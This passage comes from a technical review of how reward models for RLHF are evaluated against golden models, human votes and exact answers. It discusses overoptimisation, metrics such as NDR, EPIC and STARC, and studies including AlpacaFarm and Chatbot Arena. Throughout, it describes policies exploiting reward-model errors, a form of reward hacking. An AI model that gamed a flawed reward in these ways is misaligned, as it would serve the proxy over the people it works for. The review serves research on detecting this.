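Noise that isn't normal can also cause a fall. Imagine a proxy that matches the golden model exactly, except that one response in a thousand gets 10 extra points for some irrelevant reason, such as an unusual phrase. The golden scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy misorders a pair only if exactly one response has the bonus and it is the worse one, so its accuracy is 99.9%. Best-of-n gives the following golden rewards:

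| n | Selecting on the proxy | Selecting on the golden model | NDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.52 | 1.54 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 2.51 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.37 | 3.24 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 3.85 | 0.39 |

The bonus rarely appears among 100 samples, but among 1,000 at least one response usually has it, and the proxy selects that response regardless of its quality. The small recovery at 10,000 occurs because about ten responses have the bonus and the proxy can select the best of them. A Gaussian proxy with the same accuracy would have an NDR above 0.999 throughout. A test set of 2,733 random pairs would contain about three that expose the fault.

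### Why a low error rate does not guarantee low regret

Wen and colleagues cite a negative result from Fluri and colleagues (2024), *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*: a reward model with low training error can still produce a policy with high regret. A short argument shows how this can happen.

A proxy reward model can agree with the golden model everywhere except on a set of bad responses, which it scores above all others. If the initial policy writes responses from this set with a small total probability ε, less than a fraction 2ε of random pairs include one, so the proxy's accuracy is above 1 − 2ε. Yet a policy that maximises the proxy without restriction writes only responses from the set, and its golden reward can be as low as that of the worst response in the set. Making ε smaller brings the accuracy as close to 100% as one likes without reducing that policy's regret.

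A smaller ε does increase how far the policy has to move. If the policy keeps the initial proportions within the bad set and drops everything else, its KL divergence from the initial policy is log(1/ε). This is 6.9 nats for ε = 0.001, and every tenfold reduction in ε adds only 2.3 nats. Best-of-n offers more protection at moderate n because it can make a response at most n times as likely. With n = 100 and ε = 0.001, at most 10% of the answers can come from the bad set. A guarantee based on accuracy therefore also needs a limit on optimisation.

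Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, make the same objection to test sets in general. Good test results show only that the learned reward is accurate on the test distribution, and optimisation necessarily changes the distribution.

Equal accuracy can also hide different faults in real reward models. *R-Align* looked for such faults in the written reasons of its two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. In one illustration, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer but gives its use of bullet points as the reason. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the reasons behind RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed to match the reference reasons 59.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Of the two models' policies, only RRM-32B's collapsed.

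A policy trained on a preference for bullet points can produce them without becoming more sympathetic, an example of causal Goodhart. However, the comparison involves only two reward models, and a stated reason may not be what determined the verdict. The reference reasons are also synthetic, since Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote or compiled them and judged whether the other reasons matched them.

### Distances between reward functions

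Reward models can also be compared directly by their scores instead of by accuracy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) for this purpose. EPIC requires no policy training, so failed optimisation cannot distort it.

EPIC first removes differences that cannot affect which policy is best. In tasks with many steps, these include "potential shaping", which adds rewards along the way that cancel out over a whole episode. If a complete response counts as a single step, the calculation becomes quite simple:

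1. Sample responses to many prompts from a chosen "coverage distribution".
2. Score them with both reward models, and subtract each model's average score for the prompt.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted scores.

The distance is

D = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

It is 0 for reward functions that differ only in scale and in a constant for each prompt, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

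Under the Gaussian noise model, ρ is cos θ and D is sin(θ/2), so the distance adds no information beyond accuracy. The proxy with the rare bonus, however, has a correlation of 0.95 with the golden model, which gives a distance of 0.15, about the same as for a Gaussian proxy with 90% accuracy. The fault affects EPIC much more than it affects accuracy because a 10-point error changes the correlation more than a small one does.

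Gleave and colleagues also proved a bound on regret. For a single step, it is

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · D

where ‖R‖ is the size of the reference reward (its root mean square under the coverage distribution). K is a number large enough that no response is more than K times as likely under either optimal policy as under the coverage distribution. A policy that fully maximises a reward may always write the same response to a prompt. If the coverage distribution produces that response once in a million samples, K must be a million, and the bound is useless unless the distance is almost exactly zero.

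An experiment in a simulated maze shows how much coverage matters. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward, Mirage, that matched the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. They compared Mirage with a reward learned from preferences between trajectories, computing the distance on data collected by different policies.

| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert policy | Distance, mixture of both | True return after training |
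|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2. With data from the random or the expert policy alone, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than the learned reward did, although Mirage produced a far worse agent. Only a mixture of the two visited the spot often enough to reveal the problem. A language model's possible responses are much harder to cover than a maze, so a similar fault could easily go unnoticed.

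Skalse and colleagues developed the STARC metrics (Standardised Reward Comparison) to provide a stronger guarantee than EPIC. These metrics remove the differences that cannot change how a reward function ranks policies, rescale what remains, and measure how far apart the two functions are. Skalse and colleagues measured regret as a fraction of the range between the best and worst policies, much like the policy regret that Wen and colleagues define. They proved that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, whereas EPIC does not guarantee an upper bound on this regret.

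In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, each with 32 states and four actions, one STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, Skalse and colleagues had to use samples to estimate the distance. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 between the true reward and its exact opposite. The estimates still ranked the reward functions as expected, but a theorem about exact distances does not carry over to estimates with this much error.

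All of these methods need the reference's numerical score for every sampled response. Human labels record only which of two responses someone preferred, so researchers can compute EPIC or STARC against a golden reward model but not directly against people. Gleave and colleagues suggest a partial solution based on the triangle inequality:

D(proxy, people) ≤ D(proxy, golden) + D(golden, people)

The last term is unknown and can be large. Suppose it is 0.38, the value under the noise model for a golden model with 75% accuracy. A proxy at a distance of 0.05 from the golden model could then be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.43 from people, and one at 0.10 could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.48, so the proxy further from the golden model may be closer to people.

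### Reward variance and the speed of learning

A reward model can order every pair of responses correctly and still be poor for training a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* explains this in terms of reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over responses the current policy is likely to write.

Policy gradient methods, including PPO, compare each response's reward with the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy writes A half the time and B half the time. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, training pushes the policy towards A. If A scores 0.1 and B still scores 0, the order is the same, but the initial push is ten times weaker. Multiplying all scores by ten would fix this example, but it would not help a reward model whose scores are widely spread on responses the policy never writes and bunched together on those it does.

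The paper proves that if the average reward variance at the start is V, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

so reducing the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result holds for both the proxy and the golden reward. It also implies that the best reward model depends on the policy, because the same reward model may separate one policy's responses well and another's hardly at all.

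To test the theory, the researchers used ArmoRM, an openly available reward model, as the golden model. They relabelled preference data from the UltraFeedback dataset with ArmoRM and trained five proxy reward models, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy itself. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the differences between scores. They put all rewards on a common scale, then used each of the six models and ArmoRM itself to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, a policy gradient method. The table shows three of the proxies, the compressed version and ArmoRM.

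| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (golden) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version raised the golden reward more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of epochs, one of the proxies raised the golden reward faster than ArmoRM did, which would correspond to an NDR above 1. This advantage was temporary, because with longer training the golden reward levelled off sooner under a proxy than under ArmoRM and could fall. An NDR can therefore depend on when the researcher stops training.

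On UltraFeedback, the gain in golden reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy. A simple average of the two had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain. These correlations rest on six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be perfectly accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so the negative correlation is partly due to the design. The researchers note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with gains. The experiment is better evidence that accuracy can fail to predict gains than of how often this happens.

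A second experiment used four public reward models to train several policies, again with ArmoRM as the golden reward model. No single reward model was best for every policy. Training with RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest reward variance, produced the largest increase in the reward being trained on, but the golden reward rose by less because RM-Gemma-2B was too inaccurate. High reward variance makes a policy learn quickly even when the reward model is inaccurate.

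None of this applies to best-of-n, for which a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Reward variance may therefore help explain, along with noise between training runs, why accuracy predicted the NDR less well under PPO than under best-of-n in the rotation.

Later work from the same group at Princeton complicates the idea of an error. Shang and colleagues classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to their effect on policy gradient training. Suppose that a policy writes poor responses 49% of the time, mediocre ones 50% and excellent ones 1%, with golden rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average is 0.26. In the simplest version of their model, the push towards a response is its probability times its advantage over the average:

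- Mediocre: 0.50 × 0.24 = 0.12
- Excellent: 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074

The push towards mediocre responses is 16 times as strong as the push towards excellent ones, so training on the true reward makes mediocre responses even more common. A proxy that wrongly scores mediocre responses at 0 lowers the average reward to 0.01, and only excellent responses still score above it. This error reduces the proxy's accuracy, although it helps the policy.

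In this theory, errors on very improbable responses are harmless, at least for a limited training time, because their influence is also multiplied by the response's tiny probability. The rare 10-point bonus would thus do little harm early in policy gradient training, even though it ruins best-of-1,000. This protection weakens with longer training, because the theorem then covers only responses that start out even less probable, and the allowed initial probability shrinks exponentially with training time.

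Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design versions of accuracy that weight each mistake by how much it harms a given policy. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

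## Tests of simulated references against people and exact answers

To apply a result from a golden reward model to people, a researcher has to accept three premises:

1. The golden model agrees with people about ordinary responses, such as those in a preference dataset.
2. It still agrees with them about the responses of a heavily optimised policy.
3. The proxy's errors against the golden model resemble the errors it would make against people.

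Suppose an experiment finds that golden reward under best-of-n peaks at 1,000 samples. If the golden model's scores stop matching human judgments of the winning responses at 300 samples, the real peak may come much earlier. The real peak may also come earlier if the golden model's labels are easier for the proxy to learn than human labels. A researcher who only wants to know which of two methods is better can tolerate more error, because a fault in the golden model that affects both methods equally won't change their ranking.

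Agreement on ordinary responses is the easiest premise to test because it requires only a labelled dataset. Testing the other two premises requires either people to judge the output of optimised policies or a subject, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

### Simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the whole process from labels to finished policies. They trained policies on simulated labels and scored them with simulated annotators, then did the same with human labels and human judges.

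Their simulator had 13 annotators, each a different combination of an OpenAI model and a prompt. The prompts varied in format, in the examples they contained and in how many comparisons they asked for at once. For training labels, the simulator flipped 25% of the annotators' preferences at random. Finished policies were scored by the same 13 annotators without the flips, and the score was the share of 805 instructions on which the policy's answer beat that of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The human annotators were 16 crowdworkers, whom the researchers had selected from 34 because their judgements agreed with the researchers' own.

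The unflipped annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, and a fourth crowdworker agreed with that majority on 66%. By this measure a simulated label was about as good as one more human label, and it cost $12 per thousand instead of $300. But annotators with equal agreement rates can make different kinds of errors. A person who makes random mistakes and a model that always favours the longer answer could both reach 65%. Random mistakes cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a reward model will learn a consistent bias.

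The test of finished policies is therefore more informative. The table shows the six methods for which Dubois and colleagues trained the policy themselves and collected both scores. All six started from Meta's LLaMA 7B model.

| Method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-n winners) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
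| Supervised training, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised training, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses only | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Dubois and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the simulated and human rankings. That figure also covers models they did not train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA 7B, which almost any judge could put in the right order. Among the six methods in the table, the correlation is 0.94, because the two supervised policies, which learned from no preference labels, swap adjacent places. The four methods that did use preferences ranked in the same order under both procedures. This would happen by chance one time in 24, so the result is encouraging but based on few cases.

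The sizes of the gaps between models transferred less well. In the simulation, ChatGPT beat Davinci003 61.4% of the time and PPO beat it only 46.8% of the time, but human judges put PPO slightly ahead of ChatGPT, at 55.1% against 52.9%. Dubois and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for short answers, and they suggest that it did badly with people because the crowdworkers preferred long ones. But the simulated annotators also preferred long answers, so length can explain the disagreement only if it mattered more to the people.

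### Why consistent labels can mislead

A less accurate simulated annotator was more useful for studying overoptimisation. One GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human majority 68% of the time, more often than the pool of 13 did. But when Dubois and colleagues used a single GPT-4 prompt for both labels and scores, they found no overoptimisation. Win rates kept rising with the proxy's score, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. With human labels and judges, win rates rose and then fell, and PPO did better than best-of-1,024. The pool with flipped labels reproduced both the fall in win rates and PPO's lead.

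They suspected that the difference came from variability. To measure it, they compared single annotations with the majority of three others from the same source:

| Source of labels | Average disagreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| Pool of 13 annotators | 0.26 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 |
| Pool of 13 with 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 |

A proxy trained on very consistent labels learns its target well and leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit. Dubois and colleagues removed parts of the simulator and found that overoptimisation was strongest with both the label flips and the 13 annotators, though it also seemed to occur with the flips alone. How closely a proxy's errors under simulated labels resemble its errors under human labels therefore depends on how noisy the labels are, which a simple agreement rate does not measure.

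The same objection applies to most experiments with a golden reward model, which always gives the same score to the same response. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise it about their own work in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, noting that models' judgements tend to be more consistent than people's and calling for further validation in real settings. Their training method discourages the policy from using words that would be very unlikely in the proxy's training data. In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter golden model labelled the data and scored the policies, and the new method scored higher than five alternatives.

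Dai and colleagues tried to make the test more realistic in two ways, one of which was adding 15% label noise to the proxy's training data. Every method then scored lower on golden reward, but theirs still scored highest. Random noise imitates annotators' lapses of attention, but not differences in taste, such as one group wanting detail and another wanting brevity.

In the other experiment, they trained a reward model on an existing preference dataset and had GPT-4o compare policies from different stages of training. GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with ordinary PPO to the initial one 50.8% of the time after 79 steps, but only 46.8% after 158 steps. For the new method, the figures were 57.5% and 61.5%. The paper calls these results human evaluation, but GPT-4o made the comparisons. The experiment is evidence that the new method's advantage holds with a different model judge, but it does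 not resolve the concern about consistency.

### Golden judgements of heavily optimised responses

AlpacaFarm also directly tests whether a simulated reference stays reliable once a policy has been optimised for it. PPO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% according to the simulated annotators. Dubois and colleagues then showed people answers from the best PPO policy trained on simulated labels.

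| Policy | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO, trained on human labels | 55% |
| PPO, trained on one GPT-4 prompt's labels | 50% |
| Starting policy | 44% |
| PPO, trained on the noisy simulated labels | 43% |

The ten-point gain did not appear in the human evaluation. Each win rate has a standard error of a little under two points, so chance is unlikely to account for the whole difference. The simulator correctly ranked PPO as the best of the tested methods, since PPO also came first when trained on human labels, but it overestimated the quality of the PPO policy trained in simulation. A simulation can therefore be reliable for choosing a method even when it is unreliable for measuring how good a particular policy is.

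The GPT-4 labels produced a policy that people judged better, even though the labels were misleading about overoptimisation. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which policies get worse as the simulator used to train them reproduces human noise more faithfully.

The golden model could become less reliable on unfamiliar responses, as the proxy does. Dai and colleagues classed a policy's responses during PPO as unfamiliar if they contained any word that was highly improbable under the proxy's training data. They paired each response with one from the initial policy and checked whether the proxy ordered the pair as the golden model did. In three experiments, the two models agreed on 72% to 76% of pairs with familiar responses and 58% to 62% of pairs with unfamiliar ones. The share of unfamiliar responses grew during training.

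A larger golden model may hold up better, but if its accuracy falls too, the two declines compound. If the proxy agrees with the golden model on a share p of pairs, the golden model agrees with people on a share q, and their errors are independent, then the proxy agrees with people on

p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p and q both at 75%, this is 62.5%. If both fall to 60%, it is 52%, barely better than chance, but the accuracy measured in the experiment would still be 60%.

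Raychev and colleagues encountered this problem in their study of story writing. Their golden judge agreed with Reddit votes 79% of the time, which supports the premise about ordinary responses, at least for stories by people. The researchers trained the policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones and needs only the judge's choice between two responses. Some proxy judges produced a verdict immediately ("answer-only"), while others generated reasoning first ("thinking").

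Thinking judges agreed with the golden judge more often than answer-only judges did at every model size. Yet the answer-only judges produced policies with a higher peak golden rating in seven of eight matched settings, with an average gap of 126 Elo points across all eight. Raychev and colleagues resampled the stored comparisons and found that the 95% interval for the gap was entirely above zero in five of the eight settings. These intervals do not include variation between training runs.

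The golden judge was itself an answer-only model, so it may have been biased toward what answer-only proxies reward. To check this, Raychev and colleagues had a much larger, 235-billion-parameter judge compare the best stories from the two kinds of policy in two of the settings. It preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons.

| Size of proxy judge | Golden Elo gap | Answer-only wins implied by the gap | Wins under the second judge |
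|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 135 | 27 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| 14 billion | 269 | 33 of 40 | 25 of 40 |

The third column converts the Elo gap into a win rate with the standard formula, 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400)). The golden ratings imply about 60 wins in 80, or 75%, while the 95% interval around the observed 52.5% is 42% to 63%. Raychev and colleagues call the check inconclusive. It doesn't settle which kind of proxy judge is better, but it does indicate that the size of the golden advantage depends on the judge. Some of the difference may come from the instructions, which told the second judge to consider originality and not to favour length. The two judges also belong to the same model family, so even a clear win would have been weak evidence about human readers.

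The stories give another reason for doubt. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and an answer-only judge of the same size, 94% of the stories from the top-rated stage of training had the same opening line. The golden judge compares two stories at a time, so an opening line they share cannot count against either. A person who read ten of the stories would notice the repetition at once. Making the judge more accurate on single pairs would not help it detect this, because the fault is in the collection rather than in any one story.

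### Golden rewards and exact answers in mathematics

For a cleaner test in mathematics, Kim and colleagues took 14 openly available reward models and chose one as the golden model, a 7-billion-parameter model from Skywork that scores each step of a solution. They measured how far the other 13 fell short of the golden model and, separately, of the exact answers. They did not train these proxies on golden labels, so the set-up resembles one round of the rotation by Wen and colleagues.

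Their measure, γ, works as follows:

1. Have the policy write 1,024 solutions to each of the 500 problems in a test set called MATH500.
2. For different values of n, let a reward model pick its favourite among n solutions.
3. Score the picks with the reference, and plot the average against x, the square root of the KL divergence.
4. Fit Gao and colleagues' best-of-n law, x(α − βx), to the points. Call the curve f(x) when the reference does the picking and g(x) when the proxy does.
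5. Divide the area between the two curves by the area under f:

γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx

Both integrals run from 0 to the largest x, which is about 2.4 for n = 1,024. For example, if f(x) = x(1 − 0.2x) and g(x) = x(0.8 − 0.25x), the areas under the curves are 1.96 and 1.15, so γ is 0.81/1.96, or 0.41. As long as the proxy's curve stays below the reference's and above zero, γ is the share of the achievable gain that the proxy loses, averaged over all strengths of selection, with more weight where the gain is large. It is therefore close to one minus an average NDR.

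Kim and colleagues call γ the degree of overoptimisation, but γ can be high even when reward does not rise and then fall. For example, a reward model that picks solutions at random has a flat curve and a γ of 1.

To find out which kind of test set best predicts γ, they built 16 designs and computed the squared correlation (r²) between reward models' test scores and γ. The table shows six of the designs with MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a policy specialised in mathematics, and with the general-purpose Llama 3 8B.

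| Correct solutions against wrong ones | MetaMATH, golden | MetaMATH, exact | Llama, golden | Llama, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person, one by an early GPT-4 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Three by GPT-4o in different styles, three likewise | 0.329 | 0.408 | 0.317 | 0.318 |
| One by GPT-4o, one by Qwen1.5-7B | 0.601 | 0.683 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| One by GPT-4o, one by a random model | 0.720 | 0.820 | 0.597 | 0.601 |
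| One by GPT-4o, nine by random models | 0.870 | 0.936 | 0.805 | 0.804 |
| Three by random models, three likewise | 0.877 | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.841 |

In the last two rows, a reward model gets credit for a problem only if it ranks every correct solution above every wrong one.

With the MetaMATH policy, the golden reference understated the correlation for all 16 designs, by as much as 0.109. But it ranked them almost the same way as the exact answers did, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped, so a benchmark designer would have made the same choices with either reference. The two versions of γ also have a correlation of 0.99 across the 13 proxies, calculated from the values that Kim and colleagues publish. This is good evidence that a golden model can replace ground truth for comparing proxies.

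The golden model was less reliable for estimating how much each proxy loses. Measured against the exact answers, it has a γ of 0.416, so it misses about two fifths of the gain from perfect selection. The best proxy, a Qwen model, has a γ of 0.307 against the golden model and 0.457 against the exact answers. Using the golden model as the reference makes this proxy look much worse than the golden model, but the two are close when measured against the exact answers.

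The close match between the two columns for the Llama policy is probably an artefact. For 12 of the 13 proxies, the published γ against exact answers is about 1.764 times the γ against the golden model. Multiplying one variable by a constant leaves r² unchanged, so the two sets of γ values must have almost the same correlation with any test score. Two separate references are unlikely to differ by the same factor for a dozen reward models. A shared calculation with a different denominator could produce this pattern, but the paper does not explain it. Until it is explained, only the MetaMATH columns count as a comparison of the two references.

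The test was also easier to pass because Kim and colleagues used the exact answers to choose the golden model. They picked the reward model whose best-of-64 selections performed best, solving 56.2% of the MATH500 problems with the MetaMATH policy. In effect, they had already selected for accuracy under optimisation before they found that the model behaves like the exact oracle.

Researchers who study human preferences have no exact answers to check against and often choose a golden model by its benchmark score. In this experiment, that score would have been a poor guide. In the first row of the table, which uses the same kinds of solution as the mathematics part of RewardBench, the reward model ArmoRM scored 98.7% and the eventual golden model 79.9%, yet ArmoRM's best-of-64 selections solved only 37.8% of the problems. The 2025 work on reward variance used ArmoRM as its golden model for general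 instructions, where this weakness may matter less than in mathematics.

Kim and colleagues measured γ under best-of-n, so its relevance to PPO needs a separate test. They found an r² above 0.7 between γ and PPO results. The designs that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting PPO results, which they compared to Goodhart's law. Chance may be a simpler explanation, because all the PPO results with the MetaMATH policy lay between 26.0% and 30.2% on 500 problems, and each score has a standard error of about two percentage points.

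### Policies judged by human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, asked people instead of a golden model which policies were best. They had nine reward models score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt, labelled as preferred, with a lower-scoring one, labelled as rejected. They then used DPO to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one on each reward model's pairs, and entered them in Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question and vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Users cast 12,190 votes in six days.

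| Reward model used in training | Parameters | Arena score, compared with the initial policy's |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM | 70 billion | +38 |
| Athene-RM | 8 billion | +31 |
| InternLM2-Reward | 7 billion | +26 |
| OffsetBias-RM | 8 billion | +22 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | +11 |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward (Gemma 2) | 27 billion | −5 |
| InternLM2-Reward | 20 billion | −5 |
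| Nemotron-4-Reward | 340 billion | −6 |

The differences are small, and each policy's score has a 95% interval of about 8 to 10 points on either side. By the Elo formula, the top policy would beat the initial one 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored below the initial policy, but their intervals overlap with that policy's interval, so it is safer to say that training on these four reward models made no clear difference to voters.

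This complicates the choice of a golden model. Ono and colleagues chose a later version of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B because it ranked high on RewardBench. Frick and colleagues tested an earlier version, and voters liked the policy trained directly on it no better than the untrained one. If that version had been the golden model, the same policy would have defined an NDR of 1, the most that any proxy could be expected to achieve. Size did not predict the results either. The 340-billion-parameter reward model came last, and InternLM's 7-billion-parameter model did clearly better than its 20-billion-parameter one. These results cover only one way of using the models, a single round of DPO, which may not bring out everything a policy could learn from a reward model.

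Frick and colleagues then looked for tests that would have predicted the votes. The best single predictor was accuracy on 16,038 pairs of answers that earlier Arena users had compared. Athene-RM-70B, the reward model used to train the most popular policy, agreed with those users on 66.6% of pairs, excluding ties. This result fits the rotated experiments, in which more accurate proxies also tended to produce better policies.

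In their synthetic experiments, Wen and colleagues ranked five responses to the same prompt and found that Kendall's correlation between golden and proxy rankings predicted the NDR about as well as accuracy did. Frick and colleagues instead ranked 20 language models by how often a reward model preferred their answers, and found that Spearman's and Kendall's correlations had almost no relation to the votes. These results need not conflict, because a reward model can order 20 language models correctly while making many mistakes on individual answers, and policy training uses only its scores for individual answers.

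Accuracy also predicted the votes better when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weaker prompt categories, such as coding or mathematics, instead of by its average. The correlation with Arena scores then peaked at 0.80. They suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. Such exploitation would be hard to see in an experiment whose golden model is weak in the same category as its proxies.

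Accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes better than tests with checkable answers. Voters care about more than correctness, so the close match between golden and exact references in mathematics may not extend to chat. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with human preference accuracy fell slightly, and those with the correctness tests did not change.

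The peak of 0.80 is close to the 0.75 that Wen and colleagues found under best-of-n, but the similarity is weak evidence. With only nine policies, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96. The true value is probably lower than 0.80, because Frick and colleagues tried many combinations of measure and category and reported the highest correlation. On the other hand, they deliberately picked strong reward models that would be hard to tell apart, and a narrow range of quality lowers correlations. Because of that narrow range, the negative correlation they found between RewardBench scores and votes may not hold for more varied reward models. Malik and colleagues later found a correlation of 0.87 for RewardBench 2 using many more reward models, but with results on downstream tasks rather than human votes.

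## Errors that golden and proxy models share, and references built to expose them

The experiment counts a proxy as right when it makes the same mistake as the golden model, and as wrong when only the golden model is mistaken. A proxy's score therefore depends on how much error the two models share, as well as on how good the proxy is.

### How shared error changes the score

Let h be the human preference score of a response, with a variance of 1, and suppose that

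golden = h + s + e₁

proxy = h + s + e₂

Here s is the error that both models make, such as overrating long answers, and e₁ and e₂ are the errors specific to each model. All the terms are normally distributed and independent. If s has a variance of 0.5 and e₁ and e₂ each have a variance of 0.25, both models have a variance of 1.75 and their covariance is 1.5. Their correlation is 1.5/1.75, or 0.857, and the formula 1 − θ/π gives the proxy an accuracy of 82.8% against the golden model. The proxy's correlation with h is 1/√1.75, or 0.756, so its accuracy against people is 77.3%.

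The table keeps each model's total error at 0.75 and changes only how much of it the two models share.

| Variance of shared error | Variance of each model's own error | Accuracy against golden model | Accuracy against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| 0.32 | 0.43 | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| 0 | 0.75 | 69.4% | 77.3% |

The simulated accuracy is right only when the models share about 43% of their error variance. Otherwise it is too high or too low.

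Under best-of-16 optimisation, selecting on the proxy raises h by 1.34 in every row. The golden reward rises by 2.00 in the top row, so a third of the apparent gain is shared error. In the bottom row it rises by 1.34, which is correct, because selecting on the proxy does not favour the golden model's own errors. The bottom row's NDR is still too low, at 0.57 instead of 0.76, because the denominator includes the golden model's own noise. The top row's NDR is 0.86.

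Shared error can also reverse a comparison between two proxies. In an example using the golden model from the top row, proxy A has the same shared error plus 0.5 of its own, while proxy B has only 0.5 of its own. B is the better model, with 80.4% accuracy against people compared with 75.0% for A, but A scores higher against the golden model, at 79.6% compared with 71.2% for B. Shared error can therefore mislead even a researcher who only wants to rank proxies, unless all the proxies share it equally.

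With some human labels, a researcher can count how often both models are wrong about the same pair. The rate is 14.1% in the top row of the table and 7.4% in the bottom row. It would be 5.2% if the models' mistakes were independent. The bottom row exceeds that figure, although its models share no error, because pairs of nearly equal quality are hard for both. Joint mistakes are evidence of a shared bias only when they are more common than the difficulty of the pairs can explain.

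### Values inherited from pretraining

Pretraining is an obvious source of shared error. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models from RewardBench, all built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, so the results do not depend on which responses a policy writes.

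They then looked up where the reward models ranked 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Across 27 positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for 27 questions about the worst thing ever. The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), which is usually considered a medium effect. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

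The same split appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to these words, even before instruction tuning. To test whether preference training removes it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical data with identical settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Largely removing it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. In a further test, the gap between Qwen and the other two families remained after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's behaviour.

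In the calculation above, a leaning that comes from Llama is part of s if the golden model and the proxy are both built on Llama, and part of e₁ if the proxy is built on Gemma instead. The study compares model families with each other and not with people, so it cannot show which family is closer to human values. It would also not detect a leaning that Llama and Gemma share, and choosing models from different families would not remove that leaning from s.

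### Correlated errors in ensembles

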